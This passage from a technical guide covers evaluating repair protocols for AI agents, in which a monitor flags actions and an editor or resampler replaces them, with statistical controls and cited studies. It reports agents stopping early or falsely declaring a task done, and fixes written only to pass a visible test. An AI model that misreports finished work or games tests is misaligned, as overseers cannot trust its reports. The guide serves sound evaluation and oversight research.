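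Most runs in SecondChance continue from another model's history. GPT-6.1-sol, for example, produced none of the original errors. This exposes every model to the same mistakes, but a model may respond differently to a history it would never have written. GUI-RobustEval has a related difficulty because it converts each history into the format of the agent that takes over. Bu and colleagues still consider the trend for a single agent reliable, but comparisons between agents are less certain.

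An agent that resumes from its own failures, as in CUA-Recovery, works from a familiar history. But each agent then faces different errors, so one agent may score higher just because its errors were easier to fix.

Someone comparing repair protocols for one agent can avoid both problems by collecting that agent's own errors and starting every protocol from the same checkpoints.

A shared history is still useful for testing an editor, since editing means handing one model's work to another. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on examples of recovery and had it take over from Kimi-K3. Immediately after the error, the trained model completed 16.6% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts, while Kimi-K3 completed 11.6%. On ordinary tasks from a clean start, the trained model scored 24.5% and Kimi-K3 scored 66.9%. The trained model's advantage at recovery had disappeared by 15 steps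 after the error, and only 175 checkpoints came from Kimi-K3, so the result needs repeating. It suggests that an evaluator shouldn't choose an editor by its general success rate alone.

### How often errors occur in use

To estimate how often agents make errors, an evaluator has to label the errors in an unselected sample of runs. A set of selected errors can't be used for this. SecondChance, for example, balances different kinds of error, and CUA-Recovery discards every successful run.

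*ReflectPO* gives such rates for Qwen3-8B on each benchmark, as judged by GPT-5.6 Terra:

| | BFCL | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one error | 79.38% | 96.04% |
| Steps that contained an error | 16.27% | 28.74% |
| Wrong steps that the agent later recovered from | 19.18% | 17.48% |
| Runs with errors in which it recovered from all of them | 17.95% | 3.37% |

The τ²-bench figures imply that only about 7% of runs ended without an unresolved error, yet Qwen3-8B's reported success rate there is 33.6%. Either many runs passed with an error still in place, as in AppWorld, or the judge marked harmless steps as errors. Checking a sample of the successful runs by hand would help show which.

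Separate rates for errors and recoveries are also useful for comparing versions of an agent, because a success rate alone combines the two effects. A standard training method called Reinforce++ reduced Qwen3-8B's errors but barely changed how often it recovered from them. ReflectPO's method reduced errors further and raised the recovery rate for wrong steps by 2.49 percentage points over Reinforce++.

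How often each kind of error occurs matters because some kinds are much easier to repair than others. With a plan, models in SecondChance corrected 57 of 156 unwanted changes elsewhere in BFCL's data, but only 2 of 24 wrong values. In AppWorld, they restored a deleted record in 2 of 60 runs.

Suppose nine in ten of the wrong actions reaching the constructed editor would only delay a refund, and one in ten would pay the wrong customer. If the editor corrects 85% of the delays and 35% of the wrong payments, it corrects 80% overall. A test with equal numbers of each would give 60%. The balanced test measures repair of the rare wrong payments more precisely, but to predict how much the editor will help in use, the evaluator has to weight the result for each type of mistake by how often it normally occurs.

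### Adapt the test to editing before execution

All three benchmarks test what happens after a wrong action has run. Testing an editor that works before execution requires a checkpoint one step earlier, containing the state before the action, the agent's history, and its proposed action. The evaluator can then pass the proposed action to the monitor and editor, execute the resulting action, and let the agent continue to the end of the task.

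The evaluator should do the source runs with the protocol switched off. Otherwise the monitor would block some errors before they reached the database, and the screen would collect only the errors the monitor had missed. The evaluator also shouldn't select errors by whether the monitor flags them, because the test has to measure how many it misses.

The test also needs checkpoints before correct actions. SecondChance contains only errors, so evaluators can't use it to measure how often an editor would spoil correct actions. As with injected faults, the evaluator has to weight the results by the agent's normal error rate. The constructed protocol spoils 0.5% of correct actions. A test with only 100 of them would find no new errors about 61% of the time, so estimating that rate takes many more.

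Whether an error can be fixed has to be established again, because an error that can't be undone may still be easy to prevent. Dokme and colleagues followed 30 BFCL runs state by state. In nine, correction was possible immediately before the wrong action but no longer possible immediately after it. In 14, the error was still fixable at the end of the run, and the remaining seven were unclear. The nine irreversible errors belong in a test of editing before execution, and they may be the strongest reason to use such a protocol.

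The correction score now measures whether the replacement action is right. If the wrong action never ran, there is usually no mistake to disclose to the customer. The durability score now measures whether the agent later proposes the same wrong action, for example by trying again to refund order 4812 after the editor has replaced that call. For resampling, the agent that made the error must also generate the replacement.

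Finally, some mistakes involve no wrong change. If an agent tells a customer that a refund is done without attempting it, a monitor that checks only proposed changes has nothing to inspect. In CUA-Recovery, 10.8% of root causes were similar, with the agent stopping or reporting success too early. The evaluator can include these mistakes by treating the agent's decision to finish as an action with its own checkpoint and check.

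## Check how much of the gain comes from a second attempt

In the constructed example, the editor corrects 80% of the wrong actions it receives. The same agent would correct 69% of them if it tried again without being told anything, so the editor adds only 11 percentage points.

### Why failed tasks improve on a retry

An agent's output is partly random, so it sometimes fails tasks that it usually gets right. If an evaluator reruns the failed tasks, the agent will succeed at many of them, even though nothing about it has changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it affects any group chosen for a bad result.

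The size of the effect follows from ρ, the probability that one attempt at a particular task succeeds. The chance that an attempt fails and an independent redraw succeeds is (1 − ρ)ρ. Averaging this over all tasks and dividing by the share of first attempts that fail gives

P(redraw right | first attempt wrong) = E[ρ(1 − ρ)] / E[1 − ρ]

where E means the average over tasks. In the constructed example, the numerator is 0.1375, the figure from the earlier comparison of two unaided runs, and the denominator is 0.20, so a redraw corrects 0.6875 of the wrong actions. This is below the agent's average success rate of 0.80 because 175 of every 200 failures come from the hard tasks.

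The formula can also be written as μ − σ²/(1 − μ), where μ is the average success rate and σ² is the variance of ρ between tasks. If every task had a success rate of 0.80, the variance would be zero and a redraw would correct 80% of errors, the same share as the editor. If the agent always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the rest, a redraw would correct nothing. Readers therefore can't learn much from a published correction rate unless they know how often a plain retry would have worked.

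*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a second attempt alone helps a coding agent. GPT-5.4-mini made six attempts at each of 75 bugs in open-source Python projects, and 268 of the 449 usable attempts (60%) passed the tests. When the researchers retried the 181 failures with the original prompt and the original code, 29.8% passed. They also retried each failure in four other ways. All five retries failed in 63 cases and all five succeeded in 17, so the failures differed a lot in difficulty.

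### A blind redraw in the constructed example

Suppose the monitor flags the same 150 wrong actions and 80 right ones per 1,000 tasks, but the agent redraws each flagged action instead of passing it to the editor. These figures are constructed:

| | Unaided agent | Blind redraw | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes per 1,000 tasks | – | 103 | 120 |
| New errors per 1,000 tasks | – | 14 | 4 |
| Success on easy tasks | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.975 |
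| Success on hard tasks | 0.650 | 0.798 | 0.857 |
| Average success | 0.800 | 0.889 | 0.916 |
| pass^8 | 0.348 | 0.511 | 0.554 |

A blind redraw would have achieved 8.9 points of the editor's 11.6-point gain, so the repair-specific gain is 2.7 points. More than a third of that comes from the editor turning fewer right actions into wrong ones than a redraw would. Comparing only correction rates would not show this. Most of the improvement in pass^8 also comes from the second attempt.

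On easy tasks the editor does slightly worse than resampling, because it corrects 80% of the wrong actions, while a second attempt by the agent would correct 95%. If the operator could tell which requests were hard, the best policy would be to send only those to the editor.

The 8.9-point gain depends on the monitor, because a second attempt helps only when something picks out the wrong actions to replace. If the agent redrew 230 actions chosen at random, its average success would stay at 0.80, since each new action is as likely to be right as the one it replaces. In many coding experiments, the monitor is the test suite used for scoring, which is far better than any monitor a refund desk is likely to have.

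The formula assumes that a redraw is independent of the failed action and that the monitor catches easy and hard mistakes at the same rate. Redraws would help less than the formula implies if the agent repeats its misreadings, and more if the monitor mostly flags slips the agent would seldom repeat. An evaluator should therefore run the blind control rather than rely on a calculated result.

### The control arms

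Each control changes one thing about the protocol, so that the difference between two arms has a clear meaning.

| Arm | After a flag | What it helps isolate |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | The original action runs | How often the agent succeeds or recovers by itself |
| Blind resampling | The agent redraws without seeing the flagged action | The value of the flag and another attempt |
| Content-free notice | The agent learns that it failed, but not why | The effect of knowing about the failure |
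| Random step | The same intervention happens at a randomly chosen step | The value of intervening at the right place |
| Real diagnosis | The agent or editor receives an explanation of this error | The value of the explanation |

For a protocol that checks single actions, a blind redraw starts from the history just before the flagged action. The no-intervention arm should start there too, with the monitor still recording its flags. Agents' ability to recover can change within a run. Duan and colleagues found that when a run in ReInBench contained two errors of the same type, the agent recovered unaided from the later one in 76.0% of cases, compared with 56.8% for all pairs of errors. A control that starts from a different history might therefore have a different recovery rate.

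An agent can receive a notice with or without seeing its failed action. An arm that hides the failed action measures the effect of the notice alone, while an arm that shows it measures the combined effect of both. Experiments have used both versions, and their results aren't interchangeable.

İşcan's study of small code models shows how to isolate the effect of a diagnosis's content. İşcan replaced facts from the test run with generic advice and kept the failed program, the instruction, the layout and the number of bullet points the same. Retries with the facts solved 26 of the 290 cases, retries with the generic advice solved 11, and retries with the failed code alone solved 8. Blind resampling also solved 26, so although the facts helped much more than the generic advice, they only offset the harm from showing the failed code.

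When the editor and the agent are different models, the evaluator also needs to test the editor alone, by having it propose an action from the same history without seeing the flagged action.

### Match the number of samples and the temperature

The blind control should get as many new attempts as the repair protocol. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison standard for code. When a model wrote n programs and m repairs of each, it compared the result with that of n + nm independent programs.

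Olausson and colleagues compared self-repair by GPT-4 with independent sampling on a set of programming puzzles. Self-repair did 1.05 times as well when GPT-4 wrote 10 programs and repaired each once, for a total of up to 20, but only 0.97 times as well when it wrote 2 programs and repaired each 10 times, for a total of up to 22. Whether repair seemed to help or hurt therefore depended on how the samples were divided between first attempts and repairs. Repairs based on GPT-4's own explanations of the errors passed the tests in 33.3% of cases, compared with 52.6% for repairs based on human explanations, so a weak diagnosis can make repair look less promising than it is.

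For a customer-service agent, matching samples means that if the editor gets one try per flag, the blind arm gets one redraw. If a reviewer and the agent may go three rounds, the blind arm gets up to three redraws, and the same monitor determines when to stop in both arms. If the best of several candidates is picked instead, the experiment also measures selection. Arms with equal numbers of samples can still differ in tokens and delay, since a critique can be longer than the action it concerns.

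The arms also need to run at the same temperature. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) gave four models five attempts at each of 164 Python problems, either repairing their code from error messages or sampling independently. Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% with repair and 90.9% with resampling, while Llama 3.1 8B solved 76.8% with repair and 79.9% with resampling. The repairs ran at temperature 0 and the independent samples at 0.8, so the error messages may not explain the differences. Arimbur acknowledges this and suggests adding a repair arm at a higher temperature.

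Setting the temperature to zero in both arms would be even worse, because a blind retry would then mostly repeat the first attempt. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested several ways of handling failed tool calls in small models that always chose their most probable output. Exact repeats were most common when the failed call was deleted and the model retried from the earlier history. There were 2.6 times as many as when the failure was left in the history.

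### The placebo study of small code models

In Verma's experiment, three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder attempted 378 short Python exercises. Each model first wrote its most probable program. If that program failed the tests, the model had up to eight retries at temperature 0.8 in each of four arms.

The blind arm repeated the original prompt. The placebo arm added the failed program and a notice that it was wrong. The feedback arm also gave the failing input, the expected output and the actual output, and the reflection arm additionally asked the model to explain the mistake before rewriting the program. The table gives the percentage of exercises solved:

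| Model size | No retry | Blind | Placebo | Feedback | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7 billion | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

With the smallest model, the placebo and feedback both scored 12.2 points above no retry and 6.1 points below blind resampling, so the details of the failed test added nothing measurable. With the 3-billion model, the placebo scored 6.9 points below blind resampling, and feedback's small advantage over the placebo was not statistically significant. With the largest model, none of the differences from blind resampling was significant.

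Every repair arm would have beaten a baseline with no retries at every model size, but only reflection with the largest model beat blind resampling, and by just 0.8 points.

### Anchoring on the failed attempt

Verma's explanation is anchoring, meaning that a model that sees its failed program tends to make small changes to it when it should start again. Verma measured this by comparing the code from consecutive attempts, using a score based on their longest matching sequences, where 1 means identical. Showing a model its failed program raised the average similarity by 0.30 to 0.38. Between 33% and 68% of these retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt (a score above 0.95), compared with 2% to 14% of blind retries.

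Longer prompts alone don't seem to cause the penalty. When Verma added two solved exercises to the prompt instead, the models' success rates on first attempts didn't change significantly. The penalty also appeared with an unquantized version of the smallest model, which stores its parameters at higher precision, and with two sizes of DeepSeek-Coder. The placebo did 13.8 points worse than blind resampling with the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 4.5 points worse with the 6.7-billion-parameter one.

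Across these six configurations, the penalty shrank as the success rate of the first attempt rose, with a correlation of 0.96. This fits the explanation, because staying close to the first program works better when that program is better. But there are only six points, and two of them are the same model at different levels of precision.

The similarity score also has a weakness as a measure of harm, because a retry can fix a program by changing one wrong character and still score almost 1. The score also doesn't explain every difference between the arms. At two of the three sizes, the placebo solved fewer exercises than feedback even though its retries were slightly less similar.

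Gumaan measured a related effect in tool calls, which are closer to a refund agent's actions. He took an action that had failed and compared the model's probability of writing it again before and after the failure appeared in the history:

G = log P(action | history) − log P(action | history + failed action + error)

A positive G means the model has become less likely to repeat its mistake. G was negative for all six models tested, which had 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. When the models chose among four candidate actions, their average probability of repeating the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

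To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that didn't indicate success or failure. This version still produced 83% of the effect, so the main problem was that the model could copy the text of its earlier call. Replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. Telling the model not to repeat the call did not reduce the effect.

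These tests created failing calls by altering correct ones, rather than using mistakes the models had made. A test of a refund agent should use the agent's own errors and count how often a redraw calls the same tool with the same arguments. Counting exact matches avoids the weakness of the similarity score, because a redraw that repeats a wrong refund unchanged does not repair it.

Verma's results apply to single functions and to models with at most 7 billion parameters. Test results also determined when the software retried and when it stopped, and an exercise counted as solved if any attempt passed. The scores are therefore closer to pass@k than to the success rate of a protocol that has to act without access to the correct answer.

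### The same comparison with a stronger coding agent

Ye and colleagues collected 181 failures in a more realistic setting, where the agent could inspect files, change code and run tests in a real project, with at most eight steps per attempt. The agent started each retry from the original code, with either no added information, the transcript of the failed attempt, a lesson the model had written from that transcript, an automatic digest of the test results, or both the lesson and the digest.

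| Added to the retry | Bug fixed | Bug fixed and other tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.8% | 28.2% |
| Transcript | 39.2% | 33.1% |
| Lesson | 37.2% | 35.6% |
| Digest | 35.4% | 30.4% |
| Lesson and digest | 39.8% | 30.9% |

Information about the failure helped in every arm, unlike with Verma's smaller models, but none of the gains was statistically significant. The 95% interval for the transcript's effect ran from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 18.9.

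The last column comes from a check that the researchers added after seeing the main results. They ran every successful retry against the project's full test suite and found that 11 of the 71 fixes made with the transcript and 3 of the 54 made by plain retries failed a test that the reference fix passed. Excluding these cut the transcript's advantage roughly in half. The fixes made with the transcript may have failed more often because seeing the failed test led the agent to write code for that test alone. A control arm needs the same broad check for damage as the repair arm.

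The transcript seems to have helped mainly by keeping the agent working. Plain retries ended without any change to the source code in 30.9% of cases, often because the agent declared the job done, compared with 13.8% for retries with the transcript. Among retries that changed the right file, success rates were similar, at 44.3% for plain retries and 46.4% with the transcript. The eight-step limit may have contributed, since some attempts ran out of steps.

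Perhaps it was enough for the agent to know that it had failed. Ye and colleagues tested this in new runs with a notice that contained no other information and did not show the failed attempt:

| Model | Nothing | Notice | Transcript | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini (156 failures) | 28% | 31% | 43% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 (85 failures) | 48% | 41% | 58% | 47% |

The notice had no significant effect with either model. The transcript did better than the notice with both, but significantly so only with GPT-5.4-mini. That was the only significant result among the twelve comparisons the researchers had planned for this follow-up, so the evidence that the transcript's content matters is suggestive at best.

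SecondChance allows a similar comparison, because Dokme and colleagues tested notice and location conditions that serve as placebos for the repair plan. Those conditions had small effects, so it is unlikely that the plan worked merely by drawing attention to the error.

### SymTrace: repair from a replayed history

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested several of these controls in *Repair or Resample?*, using multi-agent systems, in which agents divide up a task. They ran 200 web tasks on each of three software frameworks, AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, and 536 of the 600 runs failed. These failures make up the SymFail dataset. For each one, human annotators marked the earliest step where it could have been addressed and the symptoms visible at that step.

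The paper's system, SymTrace, records every response from a model or tool. To repair a run, it restarts the agents and returns the recorded responses up to a chosen step, checking that each new request matches the recorded one. It then adds an instruction and lets the agents continue with live models and tools. This keeps the history before the intervention the same, whereas a full rerun may never reach the original error.

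In the targeted arm, fixed rules checked every completed step for four symptoms: breaking a task constraint, repeating work without progress, continuing despite an unresolved error, and acting inconsistently with the plan or the results. A judge model then examined the steps the rules flagged. At the first step with a high enough score, SymTrace paused the run, replayed it to that point, and told the agent which symptoms had appeared and the evidence for them.

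The study compared this with three kinds of full rerun and with two interventions that used the same replay but only a generic instruction to check the step:

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Full rerun | 3 | 37 (6.90%) |
| Rerun with self-reflection | 3 | 23 (4.29%) |
| Rerun with a critic | 3 | 20 (3.73%) |
| Generic instruction at a random step | 1 | 20 (3.73%) |
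| Generic instruction at the last step | 1 | 7 (1.31%) |
| Targeted instruction | 1 | 108 (20.15%) |

The targeted arm did best in all three frameworks. Its lead over full reruns was largest in CrewAI, at 25.00% against 3.80%, and the differences were statistically significant in each framework. The random-step arm used the same replay but repaired far fewer failures, so replaying the history can't by itself explain the gain.

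Luan and colleagues also reran 54 successful runs three times each. Of the 162 reruns, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 runs had at least one failed rerun. This is regression to the mean in the other direction, since runs chosen for their success do worse when repeated.

One CrewAI case shows how a rerun can pass without repairing anything. The task was to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago over ten years, but the agent couldn't find the weather records in either the original run or the rerun. In the rerun, it answered 30%, disclosed that it was relying on general historical patterns, and the evaluator accepted the answer.

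### What the SymTrace comparison leaves open

The targeted arm differed from the random-step arm both in choosing a suspicious step and in describing the problem there. Luan and colleagues say they can't attribute the gain to either difference alone. Separating them would take two more arms, one with the generic instruction at the suspicious step and one with a symptom-based instruction at a random step. Calculating the repair-specific gain as defined here would also require a blind arm that replays to the suspicious step and continues without any new instruction.

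No rules or judge monitored the reruns, and their prompts were weaker controls than their names suggest. In the "unguided" rerun, agents were told that an earlier attempt had failed or was uncertain, but not what had gone wrong, so it was not a blind retry. The "critic" was the same advice about checking assumptions and evidence for every failure, so its low score is weak evidence about critics that examine the actual error. All three rerun prompts also asked for only the final answer and a note on what evidence would be needed, which could have encouraged agents to answer without looking anything up.

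All models ran at temperature 0. Outcomes still varied, partly because the live websites and the hosted model could respond differently each time. A higher temperature would have given the reruns more chance to find another solution.

Judging by the study's own data, its rerun arm seems to have done worse than fresh attempts should. If repeated runs are independent draws from the same process, successes should turn into failures as often as failures turn into successes. There were 64 successful runs, and 52% of their reruns failed, so one round of reruns should have turned about 34 successes into failures. It should also have turned about 34 of the 536 failures into successes, or 6.3%. By the same reasoning, three rounds should have repaired roughly 12% to 16%, but the rerun arm repaired only 6.90%.

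This gap may be partly due to the rerun prompt, to changes in the websites between runs, or to attempts that never started properly. Three attempts at each unrepaired failure and at least one at each repaired failure add up to at least 1,534 reruns, but the study lists only 1,021 calls to the model for this arm. Either the log of calls is incomplete or many attempts ended before reaching the model. The study counts framework errors as failed repairs, so if many attempts did end early, reruns would look less effective than they are.

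Even with these corrections, one targeted intervention probably beats one fresh attempt, since 20.15% is well above 6.3%. Its advantage over three fresh attempts is much less certain than the published ratio of almost three to one suggests.

The targeted arm was also tested only on failed runs. Its threshold was low enough to select a step in all 536 of them, and it might select one in many successful runs too. The number of new errors it would introduce there is unknown, but it could be large given how often successful runs failed when repeated.

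### Repeat the repair

Another way to detect a lucky retry is to give the agent the same task again. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) describes agents that keep a written lesson after repairing a mistake. Their repairs held 76.9% of the time on the second encounter with a task and 67.3% on the third. For agents that had simply retried, the figures were 52.4% and 42.9%. Each encounter allowed up to two full attempts, so tasks "repaired" by a plain retry were often still difficult for the agent.

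A retry that succeeds by chance does not change ρ. In the constructed example, a task that failed once and then passed on a blind redraw has a 70% chance of passing on another fresh attempt, only slightly more than the 69% for all failed tasks.

An editor that keeps no memory needs a different version of this test, because it can't carry a lesson from one encounter to the next. The evaluator can save the state just before the wrong refund on order 4821, then run the editor and the blind redraw from there ten times each. If the editor blocks the refund and explains the return process in all ten runs, while the blind redraw does so in six, the editor has probably recognised the problem. If both succeed in six, the editor's critique adds nothing on that order, even if a successful edit looks convincing. Repeating this for many orders, chosen without regard to whether the editor had already fixed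 them, gives the repair-specific gain for flagged errors.

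## Check how much of the gain comes from best-of-n selection

The blind redraw in the last comparison ran without another check. Many resampling protocols instead send each new action back to the monitor and resample until one passes. The monitor then determines both when the agent tries again and which attempt is executed, so part of the gain may come from selection.

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) shows that this procedure is equivalent to a form of best-of-n in which the agent draws n actions at once, the monitor passes or rejects each one, and the software picks at random from those that passed. Picking at random is equivalent to shuffling the candidates and taking the first that passed. Independent draws already come in random order, so an agent that draws one action at a time and stops at the first pass is right just as often and uses fewer draws.

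### Why more draws cannot lift the limit

Let a be the probability that the monitor passes a right action and b the probability that it passes a wrong one. As before, ρ is the agent's chance of getting the task right in one draw. A draw is right and passes with probability ρa, and it is wrong and passes with probability (1 − ρ)b. The probability that an accepted action is right is therefore

ρa / (ρa + (1 − ρ)b)

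This formula does not depend on the number of draws. After each rejection the agent draws again with the same ρ and the same monitor checks the result, so a tenth draw that passes is no more likely to be right than a first draw that passes. More draws only raise the chance that one passes. If a task with no accepted action counts as a failure, the success rate after at most n draws is the limit above multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, where s = ρa + (1 − ρ)b is the chance that a single draw passes.

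Acceptance multiplies the odds that an action is right by a/b. The monitor in the constructed example flags 10% of right actions and 75% of wrong ones, so a = 0.90, b = 0.25 and the multiplier is 3.6. The limit is 0.986 on easy tasks and 0.870 on hard ones, with a mean of 0.928. For the limit on hard tasks to reach 0.95, the monitor would have to pass fewer than 9% of wrong actions.

Unlimited resampling thus beats the single edit, which scored 0.916. But the monitor checks every resampled action in this comparison and never checks the edited one. A fair comparison must also let the monitor re-check the edited action and send it back if it fails. The constructed figures below assume that the editor performs equally well on every attempt, that the monitor judges each version independently, and that the last allowed replacement runs unchecked:

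| Replacements allowed | Resampling | Editing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.889 | 0.916 | 2.7 points |
| 2 | 0.916 | 0.935 | 2.0 points |
| 3 | 0.924 | 0.939 | 1.5 points |
| No limit | 0.928 | 0.940 | 1.2 points |

Resampling with no limit on replacements gains 12.8 points, compared with 14.0 for editing, so the agent's own samples and the monitor's selection account for nearly all of the improvement.

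### What imperfect tests do to resampling

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed this limit in code generation in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They accepted programs that passed the original tests for two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP, then checked the accepted programs against much larger hidden test suites. Weaker models' accepted programs failed the hidden tests more often than those of stronger models. In many cases, a weak model could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

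They also penalized wrong programs that were accepted. Even with no penalty for computation, the best number of attempts was often below 10, because the tasks that needed many attempts were also the ones where a wrong program was most likely to be accepted. For the weakest models, it was sometimes best not to try at all. A refund desk has the same problem. If the agent always gets a certain request wrong, the constructed monitor blocks its first attempt 75% of the time, but over eight attempts it passes a wrong refund 90% of the time.

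Iyengar has since tested the limit on public data from 26 models and several kinds of verifier. On competition mathematics, Llama-3-8B-Instruct eventually produced a right answer to 98% of problems, but taking the most common answer never got far above 43%. Selection can also lower the success rate when the agent has only one attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, using a language model to screen a coding agent's single attempts lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the screener rejected correct patches and there were no others to use. Every arm of a comparison therefore needs the same rule for what happens when no action passes.

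Iyengar also confirmed that b depends on which model produced the wrong answer. HumanEval's original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. This is compatible with the result for weak models, because GPT-4o writes so few wrong programs that its accepted programs are still more reliable.

An evaluator who adds a re-check should measure the monitor's pass rates separately for edited actions, because a strong editor's mistakes may look more plausible than the agent's. If the constructed monitor passed half of the editor's wrong actions, the limit for editing would fall from 0.940 to 0.930, and editing would lose almost all of its advantage over resampling.

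### When the monitor repeats its mistakes

So far we have assumed that the monitor's mistakes are independent from one draw to the next, but a real monitor may misread the return policy for order 4821 the same way each time. How this affects the limit depends on which kind of mistake the monitor repeats.

Suppose the constructed monitor still passes 25% of wrong actions overall, but passes every wrong action on a quarter of tasks and none on the rest. On the hard tasks in that quarter, the limit falls from 0.870 to 0.626, which is below the unaided agent's 0.65 because the monitor discards only right actions there. The average limit still rises to 0.946, because resampling becomes perfect on the other tasks.

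Repeated false alarms are worse than repeated misses. If the monitor rejects every right action on a tenth of tasks and none elsewhere, only wrong actions can pass on that tenth, and the average limit drops from 0.928 to 0.841. If both kinds of mistake repeat, independently of each other, the average limit is 0.855, and on 7.5% of tasks no action passes however many times the agent tries.

A common remedy is to ask the monitor several times and take a majority vote, but this only removes random mistakes. A majority vote of nine checks passes about 5% of the wrong actions that have a 25% chance of passing a single check, but 73% of those with a 60% chance.

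Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, observed this with judges that decide whether an agent's work meets a single written requirement, called a rubric. GPT-OSS-120B judged each rubric from a sample of coding runs nine times. It was usually right on 80.2% of the rubrics, and majority voting made it almost always right on those. It was usually wrong on the other 19.8%, and voting made it wrong more often. In that group, a single verdict was correct 10.5% of the time, a majority of three 6.5% and a majority of nine never. The majority of nine was bound to be wrong there because the same nine verdicts determined which rubrics belonged to the group, which contained only about 33 rubrics.

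The judge's overall score was 0.6 points higher with three votes than with one, but 3.6 points lower with nine. The other five judges in the voting test all gained from nine votes on the coding rubrics, by 0.6 to 4.0 points, so repeated voting is not generally harmful. An evaluator has to test its effect on the monitor they are using.

Voting among different models has a similar weakness. Iyengar used verdicts from eight language models and found that a third of the wrong answers on a mathematics benchmark were accepted by at least six of them. Using nine verdicts instead of one raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and for right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, so a/b fell slightly and success barely changed. But on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the extra verdicts separated right from wrong answers better and raised success by 1.2 to 4.8 points.

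The best judges may be the least independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that frontier models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, even when the models came from different companies. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three judges was only 0.06 points more accurate than the best single judge. Peng and colleagues found less overlap, with three leading models sharing 16% to 21% of their errors. But two independent judges that are each wrong 10% of the time would share only about 5% of their combined errors, so even this result suggests that the models tend to fail on the same cases.

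### The comparison to run

To separate repair from selection, an evaluator can run the following arms from the same checkpoints, with the same agent and monitor. Each arm has the same maximum number of candidate actions and monitor checks, except that plain editing deliberately uses only one edit:

| Arm | Where candidates come from | Which action runs |
|---|---|---|
| Blind best-of-n | The agent draws n actions from the same history | One that the monitor prefers |
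| Resampling | The agent draws up to n actions, one at a time | The first that passes |
| Editing | The editor rewrites a flagged action once | The edited action, unchecked |
| Editing followed by selection | The original action and up to n − 1 edits | One that the monitor prefers |
| Perfect selector | The candidates from any arm above | A right one, if there is one |

The repair-specific gain is the score for editing followed by selection minus the score for blind best-of-n. Plain editing shows what the editor achieves without a second check. If the monitor only passes or rejects actions, resampling and blind best-of-n should score about the same. If they don't, the draws may not be independent, perhaps because rejected actions stay in the agent's history.

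When a monitor gives scores, as many do, best-of-n can choose the highest-scoring action. As n grows, its accuracy then approaches the share of right actions among those with the highest scores, which may be higher or lower than the share among all actions that pass. In Iyengar's data, choosing the highest score from a combined scoring system reached 86% to 93% on the mathematics benchmark, well above selection by judges' verdicts. On GPQA it reached about 43%, less than selection by a single judge's verdict. Both selection arms therefore need the same selection rule.

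The perfect selector gives an upper bound and separates the editor's contribution from the monitor's. In the constructed example, two independent draws contain at least one right action in 93.8% of tasks, while an original action and its edit contain one in 96.0%. Editing therefore adds right candidates that a second draw would not have supplied. If the two figures were equal, editing followed by selection could have an advantage only if edits were easier for the monitor to judge.

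*Blind Spots* (2026) measures a selector by the share of the possible gain it recovers, (best-of-n − pass@1) / (pass@n − pass@1). In one set of terminal tasks, 42.0% of attempts succeeded, and 85.0% of tasks had at least one success in 32 attempts. As selectors, GLM-5.2 recovered 53% of that gap and smaller models recovered 28% to 31%. By the same measure, the constructed monitor recovers about 64% over eight draws.

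All selectors should choose from the same candidates. *SkillTV-Bench* (2026) does this by storing complete runs in advance, sampling from them, and giving every judge the same sample. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* also used a fixed pool. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, its trained verifier with 4 billion parameters reached 90.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.3%. An evaluator who gave the editing arm the better verifier could mistake this 5.9-point difference for a benefit of editing.

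When the monitor re-checks an edit, it may pass a new error that the editor introduced. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the share of plans a verifier accepts can keep rising over several rounds of repair while the share that are valid falls. In a deliberately difficult test on grade-school mathematics, five compulsory rounds of repair ended 60.6 points below a method that stopped when another round was likely to do more harm than good. That method used 0.72 rounds on average. The monitor's pass rate is therefore no substitute for the grader's verdict, and the original action should remain among the candidates so that a bad edit does not automatically replace it.

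Selection alone can produce a gain that looks like repair. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), an agent proposed four or eight actions at every step, and a second model chose one before anything ran. This improved accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 5–10% and made repeated runs more consistent. The agents also tested their work more and repeated failed commands less, although the second model never rewrote an action or explained a mistake. With two candidates, the results were close to the baseline.

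The selectors in that experiment were stronger than the agents. Kimi-K3, for example, solved about 88% of the tasks by itself, while the two agents solved 47% and 73%. A strong selector, like a strong editor, should therefore also attempt the task alone as a control.

### Keep the grader's tests away from the selector

If the selector can run the tests that decide the final score, b is zero by definition, because any action that passes them counts as right. The limit then rises to 1 on every task the agent can ever get right, and each arm's score becomes the pass@n of its own candidates.

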